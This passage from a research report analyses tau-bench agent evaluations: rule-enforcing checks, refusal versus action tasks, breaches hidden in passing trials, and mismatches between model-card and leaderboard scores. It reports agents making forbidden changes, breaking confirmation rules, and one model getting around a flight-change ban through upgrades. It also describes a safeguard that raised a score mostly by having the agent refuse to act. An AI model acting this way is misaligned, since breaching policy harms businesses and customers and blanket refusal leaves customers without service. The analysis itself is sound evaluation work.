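A fired check is only a rough sign of an unguarded task. Every agent has the same tools, so the set of unguarded tasks should also be the same. In Palumbo and colleagues' experiment, however, the rules blocked calls on 19 tasks for GPT-5.2 and on only two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools would have let Gemini make the same forbidden changes, but it rarely attempted them.

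The group where a check fired therefore leaves out unguarded tasks on which the agent behaved well. Its score is also low partly by definition, because an agent that attempts a forbidden change will usually fail the task if the tool carries it out. So GPT-5.2's success rate on all the unguarded tasks is probably higher than 33.3%. The split does show that many of the model's failures occur on the same tasks, and that a simple check can prevent a good number of them.

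Some tasks may be in the group by mistake. In the audit, the baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, so a task on which only that check fired may not have involved a breach. The "read first" check was wrong in 20 of its 90 blocks. With GPT-5.2, three tasks where checks fired had lower scores with the checks than without them.

Chance can also change these figures by four tasks. When Palumbo and colleagues enforced their rules, the number of tasks GPT-5.2 passed every time rose from 16 to 20 of the 31 on which the rules blocked nothing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 38 to 34 of 48 such tasks. On the 19 tasks where the rules did block something, GPT-5.2 went from 1 to 11, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

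The GPT-5.2 result in *Reason Less, Verify More* is weaker evidence than the one for GPT-4o-mini. Reddy and colleagues call it suggestive. They didn't replicate it, and the 95% interval for the 10.4-point gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8. Palumbo and colleagues found a 14.5-point gain for the same model, from 63.0% to 77.5%, but they used different rules and a different simulated customer, so their finding supports the result without replicating it. In their experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5.

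The agent also receives the reason for each block, and that reminder, rather than the block itself, may account for part of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. They wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the checks may work less well on other airline requests.

A domain score can hide a weak group of tasks, but a score for a selected group can also exaggerate a problem. In the same GPT-4o-mini runs, the gain was 12.4 points over all 50 tasks, 30.0 points over a selected set of eight with many policy breaches, and an average of 9.0 points over the other 42. A vendor selling such checks could truthfully quote the 30 points, and readers could not tell that the figure came from the most favourable sixth of the domain. Reports of subset results should include the full-domain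 result and explain how the tester chose the tasks.

### The same kind of check in retail

If permissive tools cause the failures, adding checks should help much less in retail, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Reddy and colleagues added checks on eight retail tasks, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The interval for the change includes zero, and a bug in one of the checks explains most of the fall, so this small test shows at most that no large gain was available.

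Larger tests gave similar results. Palumbo and colleagues found that the average score across their three models rose by 6.8 points in the airline domain (74.7% to 81.5%) and 1.1 points in retail (86.3% to 87.4%). In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn the written policies into checks, then tested a small open-weight agent, gemma-4-26B. With the checks, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% in the airline domain and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% in retail. Neither change was statistically significant at k = 1, but the airline gains at k = 2, 3 and 4 were.

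In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found that adding checks did not significantly change task success across retail, airline and telecom combined. Over five Qwen models, success was 72.7% without checks and 70.9% with checks that explained each refusal. Pooling the domains would make it hard to see a gain confined to the airline tasks, the smallest of the three groups.

However, the retail tools don't enforce every policy rule. Palumbo and colleagues' rules blocked at least one call by GPT-5.2 on 40 of the 114 retail tasks. Across the three models, common reasons were that the agent had not checked whether a product was available, had not obtained the customer's confirmation, or was sending a refund to the wrong place. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 succeeded 70.0% of the time on those 40 tasks and 89.9% on the other 74. The gap is smaller than in the airline domain, but the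 retail average also combines two groups of tasks with different success rates.

Few benchmarks can show whether this happens outside τ-bench. The benchmark's tools must carry out forbidden calls, a program must be able to decide from the records whether a call is forbidden, the scoring must detect the wrong result, and the tasks must tempt the agent to break the rules. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark that met all four conditions and found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of office tasks with permissive tools, but its cooperative users rarely gave the agent a reason to break a rule. Most of the evidence on permissive tools therefore comes from the same 50 airline tasks, and agreement between studies that share those tasks is weak evidence about other businesses.

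### Tasks that require refusal and tasks that require action

Testers can also group tasks by their correct outcome, which they know before any agent runs. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) separate tasks where the agent must refuse a forbidden change from tasks where it must complete a permitted one. They ran GPT-5.4 four times on each task, with no added checks.

| Domain | Refusal tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 | Action tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 |
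|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 24 | 86.5% | 75.0% | 26 | 43.3% | 19.2% |
| Retail | 7 | 92.9% | 85.7% | 107 | 79.2% | 57.9% |
| Telecom | 43 | 72.1% | 44.2% | 71 | 18.0% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.4's overall telecom score here is 38.4%, far below the 98.9% that OpenAI reported, so the set-ups clearly differ. The table is useful for comparing groups of tasks within one set-up but not for judging the model.

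Refusal tasks are the stronger group in every domain. This is consistent with GPT-5.2 doing worst where a check fired, because the two ways of grouping tasks measure different things. A refusal task stays in its group even when the agent refuses correctly, and an agent can pass many such tasks by leaving the database alone. A check can also fire on an action task, for instance when the agent should change one reservation but tries to cancel another.

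The two kinds of failure also have different consequences. When GPT-5.4 fails an action task, a customer usually doesn't get the right service, whereas failing a refusal task may mean the airline gives away money or a seat. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of four trials on six of the 24 airline refusal tasks, even though it scored 86.5% on them, compared with 43.3% on action tasks.

Kang and colleagues also tested three safeguards with the same agent. ToolGuard turns the policy into code that checks each tool call. PolicyGuard has a language model read the conversation and compare each proposed change with a checklist. PolicyGuide, their own system, uses a second model to follow the policy's steps throughout the conversation and give the agent its next instruction.

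| GPT-5.4, airline | Refusal tasks, pass^1 | Action tasks, pass^1 | All tasks, pass^1 | All tasks, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% | 52.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% | 58.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

With PolicyGuard, the agent passed every trial of every refusal task, which suggests that its earlier failures on these tasks came from forbidden changes that a check could catch. Its success on action tasks hardly changed. With ToolGuard, the agent made fewer mistakes on refusal tasks but completed only half as many action tasks. ToolGuard therefore lowered the overall pass^1 but raised pass^4, and only the separate scores for refusal and action tasks show why.

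A safeguard can raise an agent's score substantially just by stopping it from acting, as happened with a second model that Yu and colleagues tested. Without checks, Llama-3.3-70B passed 22.8% of its 250 airline trials and made 413 calls to tools that change the database. With checks, it passed 46.8% but made only 28 such calls, while the checks refused another 250 calls. It therefore changed nothing in at least 89 of the 117 trials it passed. Kang and colleagues class 48% of the airline tasks as refusal tasks, so an agent could score close to 46.8% by refusing everyone. The checks would make this agent safer for an airline to use, but customers would rarely be able to change a booking.

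A better way to find the unguarded tasks is to inspect the tools before testing any agent. For each task, a tester can write down the most likely breach, make that call on a copy of the database, and list the task if the tool doesn't block it. The list would be the same for every model and could include both refusal and action tasks. A developer could then publish pass^k on the listed tasks next to the domain score, without choosing the tasks after seeing the results.

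### Breaches that earn full marks

All the scores so far count a trial as a pass if it reaches the right outcome, even if the agent broke a rule on the way. Palumbo and colleagues searched for such breaches in the 1,368 retail trials they had run without added rules. In 17 trials, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials still got full marks.

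They also found agents changing the delivery address after changing the items in an order, although the policy requires changing the address first. The tool allowed this, and the final database was the same either way. The agent got full marks in all three trials where it changed the address in a later turn, and in six of the eight where it made both changes in one batch. In two more trials, it got full marks despite changing an address without first getting the customer's confirmation.

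Most of these breaches are minor. A product catalogue contains no private information, and the customers whose address and items changed in the wrong order still got what they wanted. The breaches are also rare, occurring in no more than about 2% of the passing trials. But Palumbo and colleagues systematically counted breaches of only two rules, so the total is probably higher.

Yu and colleagues looked at many more rules, 16 for the airline domain and 11 for retail. They kept these separate from the rules they used to block calls, and applied them to every call that could change the database. Without any checks in force, 66.3% of these calls by gemma-4-26B in the airline domain and 30.8% in retail broke at least one rule.

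These rates depend heavily on how one reads the rule that customers must confirm each change. Suppose an agent lists two cancellations, the customer says yes once, and the agent makes both. The second cancellation is a breach if every change needs its own confirmation, but not if one yes covers everything the agent has just listed.

| gemma-4-26B, no checks | One confirmation per change | One confirmation per list |
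|---|---|---|
| Airline calls that break a rule | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Retail calls that break a rule | 30.8% | 13.6% |

Yu and colleagues think the policy's wording supports the stricter reading. But in ordinary customer service, most people would probably take one yes to a clear list as consent, so the right-hand column is the safer estimate of breaches that would matter to a customer. Even on the looser reading, more than a third of the airline calls broke a rule.

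The measurement contains errors. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of 159 calls against the same rules, and its judgments matched their program's on only 82. They then checked the 77 disagreements against the records. In 30 of them, the model's judgment was factually wrong; four times, for example, it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour deadline. Another 43 were disagreements over how to read the confirmation rule. In three, the program had missed a breach, and one remained unresolved.

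The program also counted some permitted cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets as breaches, a fault that this comparison did not reveal. Without those upgrades, the airline rate falls only from 66.3% to 63.5%. The judge's mistakes suggest that adding a language model to the scoring, as Yao and colleagues once suggested, may not reliably catch unscored breaches. Sankar and colleagues' judge model calls for the same caution. It reported that an agent broke the policy in 9.7% of trials without checks, but it was one of the five models under test and graded its own conversations too. Sankar and colleagues also replayed the trials against a fixed set of formal rules and confirmed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 trials.

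Many of the breaches found by Yu and colleagues occurred in trials that passed. Without checks, gemma-4-26B passed 239 retail trials, and 52 of them contained at least one breach on the stricter reading, or about 24 on the looser one. In the airline domain, 17 of its 98 passes contained a breach on the stricter reading, or about 9 on the looser one. The agent broke rules more often in the airline domain, but the share of passes containing a breach was no higher than in retail, because a forbidden airline change usually produces the wrong final database and so fails the task.

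Yu and colleagues therefore report a second score, in which a trial passes only if it reaches the right outcome without breaking any of the rules they check. On this score, gemma-4-26B's retail success rate drops from 52.4% to 41.0% on the stricter reading and to 47.1% on the looser one. Its airline pass^5 drops from 20.0% to 16.0% on the stricter reading, because it broke a rule at least once on two of the ten tasks where it reached the right outcome in every trial.

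## Do model-card figures match verified leaderboard results?

Model-card figures seldom match verified leaderboard results closely. Of the eight models compared below, only GPT-5.2 has developer and independent figures that nearly agree. The figures for the other seven differ by 8 to 60 percentage points. For each of those seven, the two tests also seem to have used different tasks, software or settings, so the gaps are only weak evidence that developers misreported scores.

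### What "verified" means

Sierra marks leaderboard entries with full trajectories as verified after independent validation. Its launch post doesn't explain who does the validation, or whether they rerun the agent or only check the stored conversations.

The difference matters because a checker can verify only some things from stored conversations. The tools behave the same way every time, so the checker can replay the recorded calls on a fresh database, compare the final state with the answer key, and recalculate the score. This would expose a missing task or a failed trial counted as a pass, but not a developer who ran the test ten times and submitted only the best run. If scores on the 50 airline tasks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, as in the earlier example, the best of ten runs will be about 7.5 points too high on average, even though every conversation in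 it is genuine.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses a stricter definition of "verified". A tick on its *TAU-bench Airline* page means that the HAL team reproduced the result. A second run makes it much harder to present a lucky result as typical, but it is expensive. One run of the 50 airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.1 cost HAL as much as $180, so eight runs would cost over $1,400. On HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* page, one run with GPT-4.5 cost $1,135. Cost may be why all 33 entries on the two pages list only one run.

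Other leaderboards define "verified" differently. For Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, it means that a member of the benchmark's team ran the evaluation. ARC Prize verifies scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, using semi-private tasks. This gives some protection against the model having seen the test during training, which neither replaying nor rerunning can detect. The τ-bench tasks are public, so they don't offer this protection.

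LLM Stats lists 30 scores for telecom, 23 on its *TAU-bench Airline* page and 25 on its *TAU-bench Retail* page. It counts all 78 as self-reported and none as verified. The scores may still be accurate, but a reader of those pages has to trust the developers who reported them.

"Verified" in a benchmark's name, as in SWE-bench Verified or the corrected τ-Bench Verified by Cuadron and colleagues, means that people checked the tasks. A developer can still report a score on such a benchmark that nobody outside the company has checked.

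### Two verified scores for one model

HAL's airline table lists two verified scores for GPT-5 with medium reasoning, 48% and 30%. Each row pairs a model with a *scaffold*, HAL's word for the agent software, so the two scores probably come from different scaffolds.

Eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting appear twice in the table, and their two scores differ by 20 points on average, so GPT-5 is not unusual. The smallest gap is 4 points, for Claude Opus 4.1 without a stated reasoning level, and the largest is 38, for o4-mini with high reasoning, which scores 56% in one row and 18% in the other. If the standard deviation of a single run is 4.9 points, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by 5 to 7 points, so chance can't explain most of these gaps.

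A verified score therefore reflects both the model and the software it runs in. OpenAI's 62.6% for GPT-5 is 33 points above HAL's lower verified score of 30%, but 15 points above HAL's other verified score, so using the lower one makes OpenAI look worse. The table below uses HAL's higher score for each model, because a developer has good reason to choose software that suits its model.

### Eight models side by side

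The developers' figures come from earlier sections, except for Gemini 3 Pro's, which comes from Google DeepMind's page for that model. Palumbo and colleagues split their tasks into two groups, so their figures here are averages over all the tasks without their added rules. "Matched" means the scores are for the same domain and close enough for chance to explain the difference. "Known difference" means the two tests covered the same domain but their set-ups differed in an identifiable way. "Not comparable" means the tests measured different things, or too little is known about the settings.

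| Model and domain | Developer's figure | Independent figure | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, retail | 82.0% | 82.9% (Palumbo and colleagues, 4 trials) | Palumbo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the customer | Matched |
| GPT-5, airline | 62.6% | 48% (*TAU-bench Airline*, 1 trial) | τ²-bench against τ-bench; HAL used medium reasoning | Known difference |
| o3, airline | 64.8% | 54% (*TAU-bench Airline*, 1 trial) | τ²-bench against τ-bench; HAL used medium reasoning | Known difference |
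| Claude Opus 4.1, airline | 63% | 54% (*TAU-bench Airline*, 1 trial) | τ²-bench against τ-bench | Known difference |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 70.1% original, 87.8% corrected | 78.5% (Palumbo and colleagues, 4 trials) | Anthropic corrected the tasks for its second score and added instructions to the prompt | Not comparable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, average | 84.7% | 62.9% (Sierra's leaderboard, listed by Steel.dev) | Probably the domains; GPT-5.2 as the customer | Not comparable |
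| Gemini 3 Pro, average | 85.4% | 65.8% (Steel.dev) | Probably the domains and the simulated customer | Not comparable |
| GPT-5.4, telecom | 98.9% | 38.4% (Kang and colleagues, 4 trials) | Possibly the reasoning setting | Not comparable |

The two GPT-5.2 scores differ by 0.9 points, or about one retail task. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in telecom, but these scores are for retail. Changing the simulated customer can move a retail score by several points, so two differences in the test setups may have cancelled each other out. Still, the comparison gives no sign that OpenAI overstated its retail score.

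HAL's airline scores for GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 are 9 to 15 points below the developers' figures. Three gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, though a single 9-point gap could be. Cuadron and colleagues also measured an average of 45.3% for GPT-5 over three runs of the original tasks, close to HAL's 48%.

Much of the 9-to-15-point gap probably comes from the older benchmark and its software, though some may arise because the developers tuned their set-ups and HAL didn't. A gap of similar size appears between tests in which no developer took part. Princeton measured GPT-5.2 at 51.6% on the original airline benchmark, while Reddy and colleagues measured it at 61.2% on τ²-bench's version, which has some corrected answer keys. Princeton used the model's highest reasoning setting, so too little reasoning is unlikely to explain its lower score.

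HAL's reasoning limits may matter too. Its "high" setting allows 4,096 reasoning tokens for models from companies other than OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 52% and 32% in the two rows with that setting and 54% and 50% in the two without it, so the extra reasoning didn't help, at least in this test.

The GPT-5.4 pair has the largest gap, at 60.5 points. OpenAI reported a telecom score of 64.3% for the model with reasoning switched off. If Kang and colleagues ran it with little or no reasoning, that would explain about 35 of the 60.5 points. The remaining 26 or so would have other causes, such as differences in the prompts or the simulated customer. The gap is large enough to justify rerunning the test with matching settings, but it is not good evidence of wrongdoing.

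Readers can sometimes infer a minimum number of runs from a score. One run of 50 tasks can only give a multiple of 2%, and HAL's airline scores are all multiples of 2%. OpenAI's 62.6% for GPT-5, allowing for rounding, is possible only with at least seven runs of the airline tasks, assuming that every run covered all 50. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 70.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 needs at least 14 runs. Both figures are therefore probably less noisy than HAL's single-run scores, although more runs can't remove a difference in set-up.

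### Why Gemini 3 Pro has two scores

Gemini 3 Pro's score differs by almost 20 points between two sites that collect published results. Wizwand's *Agentic Performance on TAU2-Bench* page lists the model at 85.4%, and Steel.dev lists it at 65.8%.

Google reported the higher number itself, in a table on Google DeepMind's page. The table has a single row for τ²-bench, with 85.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude figure is the average of the airline, retail and telecom scores that Anthropic published (70%, 86.2% and 98%). Google probably averaged the same three domains for its own model.

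Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page later gave Gemini 3 Pro 85.3% in retail and 98.0% in telecom. If these scores come from the same runs as the average, the missing airline score is:

3 × 85.4 − 85.3 − 98.0 = 72.9

Steel.dev cites Google's technical report as the source of its 65.8% figure. But if that figure were the average of the same three domains, the airline score would have to be 14.1%. That is far too low, because Princeton HAL's *Provider: Google* page lists the model at 58.8% even on the original airline tasks, which had faulty answer keys.

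The 65.8% is more likely Sierra's average over all four domains, credited to the wrong source. Steel.dev's notes describe the entries just below it, for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as overall success rates from taubench.com, the site of Sierra's leaderboard, with GPT-5.2 as the simulated customer. Steel.dev last updated the list on April 16, 2026, about a month after the benchmark gained its banking domain, so the overall rates probably include that domain.

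GPT-5.2's scores offer a check on this explanation. Steel.dev lists the model at 69.9%. Sierra reported that it passed 25.5% of the banking tasks, and OpenAI reported 82.0% in retail and 98.7% in telecom. For the equal-weight average of the four domains to be 69.9%, the airline score would have to be 73.4%, which is plausible on corrected tasks.

Adding the banking domain doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed every banking task, its three published scores would give it an average of about 63.6% over four domains, but Steel.dev lists it at 62.9%. At least one of its scores in the older domains must therefore be lower than the one Anthropic published. Differences in the simulated customer or the prompt could be the reason.

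Steel.dev also likely made a mistake in its notes. It writes that Claude Opus 4.5's score used a "GPT-5.2 judge protocol", but explains on the same page that the benchmark compares database states to avoid using a language model as judge. The note probably refers to GPT-5.2 playing the customer. LLM Stats lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70.0% and 86.2% as scores on the original τ-bench, but Google includes them in a τ²-bench average. A reader who relied on the LLM Stats label would compare them with results from the wrong version of the benchmark.

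### Numbers copied between model cards

Scores that match to the decimal point across several documents are usually copies from one source. The Google DeepMind page for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% in retail and 99.3% in telecom, and GPT-5.2 at 82.0% and 98.7%, the same figures that Anthropic and OpenAI report for these models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists Gemini 3 Pro at 85.3% and 98.0%, the same as Google's page.

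Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods document for Gemini 3.5 Flash, states that scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless a note gives another source. Trackers also copy companies' own numbers. For example, Wizwand's 80.1% for GPT-5 is the average of the three domain scores OpenAI reported.

A company that copies its rivals' published scores avoids the risk of testing their models with settings that don't suit them. But the resulting table mixes scores from different prompts, simulated customers and numbers of trials. The 0.7-point gap between Google's 85.4% and Anthropic's 84.7% is too small to rank two models that different companies tested.

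### Changes that developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed adding instructions to the prompts of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which can cause some of the gaps between model-card and leaderboard results. An outsider who runs either model with the benchmark's default prompt is testing a different agent from the one in the model card.

Developers have a good reason to add such instructions, because a company that uses one of these models will write its own prompt and revise it when the agent makes mistakes. A score with the default prompt may be lower than the company could achieve. But a table that puts a tuned score next to a rival's untuned one does not compare the models fairly. And if the developer wrote the extra instructions after seeing which test tasks the model failed, part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

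Reporting both scores would solve much of this. The Gemini 3.1 Pro page does so for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with one row for a common harness and another for each developer's best reported result with its own software. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 64.7% with the common harness and 77.3% with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2 scores 54.0% and 62.2%. The common-harness row is better for comparing models, and the other row is better for estimating how the complete product will perform for a customer. The page doesn't split its τ²-bench results this way.

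Anthropic stopped the simulated telecom customer from ending conversations incorrectly. This removed failures that the agent didn't cause, which probably makes the agent's score more accurate. It also makes the score harder to match, because the simulated customer's errors will still cause an agent tested without the fix to fail some trials.

A gap between model-card and leaderboard scores can also come from the answer key. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 used upgrades to get around the ban on changing basic economy flights. Those trials score 0 under the original key. Sierra's check of the trajectories would confirm the 0, and a rerun by HAL probably would too, because both use the existing key. Neither would settle whether the airline should have wanted the change, a question that helps explain why Anthropic has two airline scores for one model.

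Palumbo and colleagues measured 78.5% for Opus 4.5, about eight points above Anthropic's original score of 70.1% and nine points below its corrected score of 87.8%. Readers can't tell from these gaps whether Anthropic understated or exaggerated the model's performance without knowing how closely the answer keys and prompts in the two tests matched. This problem should shrink in newer tests, since Sierra says in its *τ³-Bench* announcement that the current tasks include several fixes Anthropic proposed.

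### A leak in an independent leaderboard

Independent testers also make mistakes. On December 8, 2025, HAL removed all results for its few-shot airline agent because the example conversations in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test set. The agent could have seen worked solutions to some of the problems it had to solve.

Rerunning the agent would not have exposed the leak, because the second run would have used the same file and got a similar, possibly inflated, score. HAL's tick means that a result can be reproduced, but a reproducible result can still be invalid. To find this fault, someone had to read the agent's prompt and compare it with the test.

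The leak may also affect some of HAL's older retail results, which date from before the withdrawal. One of these, 62.6% for GPT-4o, is close to the 61.2% that Yao and colleagues reported for an earlier version of the model in the benchmark's original paper. If HAL's score came from the few-shot agent, the leak apparently helped it very little. Otherwise, the two scores are a good example of an independent test agreeing with a published result.

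HAL encrypts its agents' recorded conversations before publishing them, probably to keep the test tasks out of the web text that companies use to train models. It also publishes instructions for decrypting them, so anyone can check the conversations for other faults. If a developer made the same mistake as HAL in a private test and didn't publish its prompts and trajectories, outsiders would have no way to find the mistake.

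### What an outside test has to copy

Several organisations now offer software for running τ²-bench, so a company can test a model without writing its own harness. The results will match those on a leaderboard only if the company uses the same settings.

The model that plays the simulated customer is the easiest setting to get wrong. The *tau2-bench* guide for EvalScope, a general testing toolkit, recommends an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 because Sierra's leaderboard typically uses it. But Steel.dev's notes for newer entries on that leaderboard list GPT-5.2. A tester who follows the guide could therefore reproduce one entry on the leaderboard but not another.

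Keeping the software version the same is simpler. NVIDIA's *tau2_bench* page provides the benchmark as a *container*, a package that includes a program and everything it needs to run. The page also lists the container's digest, a code that changes if any file inside changes, so two testers can confirm that they ran identical software. The tested model and the simulated customer may still change, because the harness reaches both over the internet and their providers may update them.

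In the banking domain, testers also choose how the agent searches the bank's documents. The version from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a text-search tool called grep by default but supports other methods. Sierra found that models do better when they can explore the documents freely, for instance through a terminal, than when they use standard semantic search. When Sierra gave GPT-5.2 the right documents at the start, the success rate rose from about 25% to 40%. Two testers could report quite different banking scores for the same model just because they gave it different search methods.

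### Newer models and missing figures

Google has gradually stopped reporting τ-bench results. It gave one overall score for Gemini 3 Pro and two domain scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its May 2026 methods document for Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn't include the benchmark. The tables on the Google DeepMind page for Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen also omit it, but they include other agent tests, such as AutomationBench and Vending-Bench 2.

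For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google took more of its tool-use results from outside the company. Its MCP-Atlas scores come from the public leaderboard run by Scale AI, which created the benchmark. For Toolathlon, another tool-use benchmark, the Gemini results came from the researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who created it. A model card that quotes a leaderboard will match it automatically, so it is more useful to check whether the leaderboard's test is sound.

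Independent τ-bench results still exist for some of these models. Princeton's five-run test on the 26 retained airline tasks gives 80.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 82.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's document for 3.5 Flash has no τ-bench score to compare, and its page for 3.1 Pro has no airline score. HAL's team has paused adding new models to its main leaderboard to concentrate on measuring reliability, and the newest entries in its airline table date from August 2025. Matching model-card figures to independent results is therefore becoming harder, even though more people can run the test.

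The developers' figures in this comparison are all ordinary success rates, so even a perfect match would not verify repeated success. For GPT-5.2 in banking, Sierra published both an ordinary success rate (pass^1) of 25.5% and a repeated-success rate (pass^4) of 9.3%.
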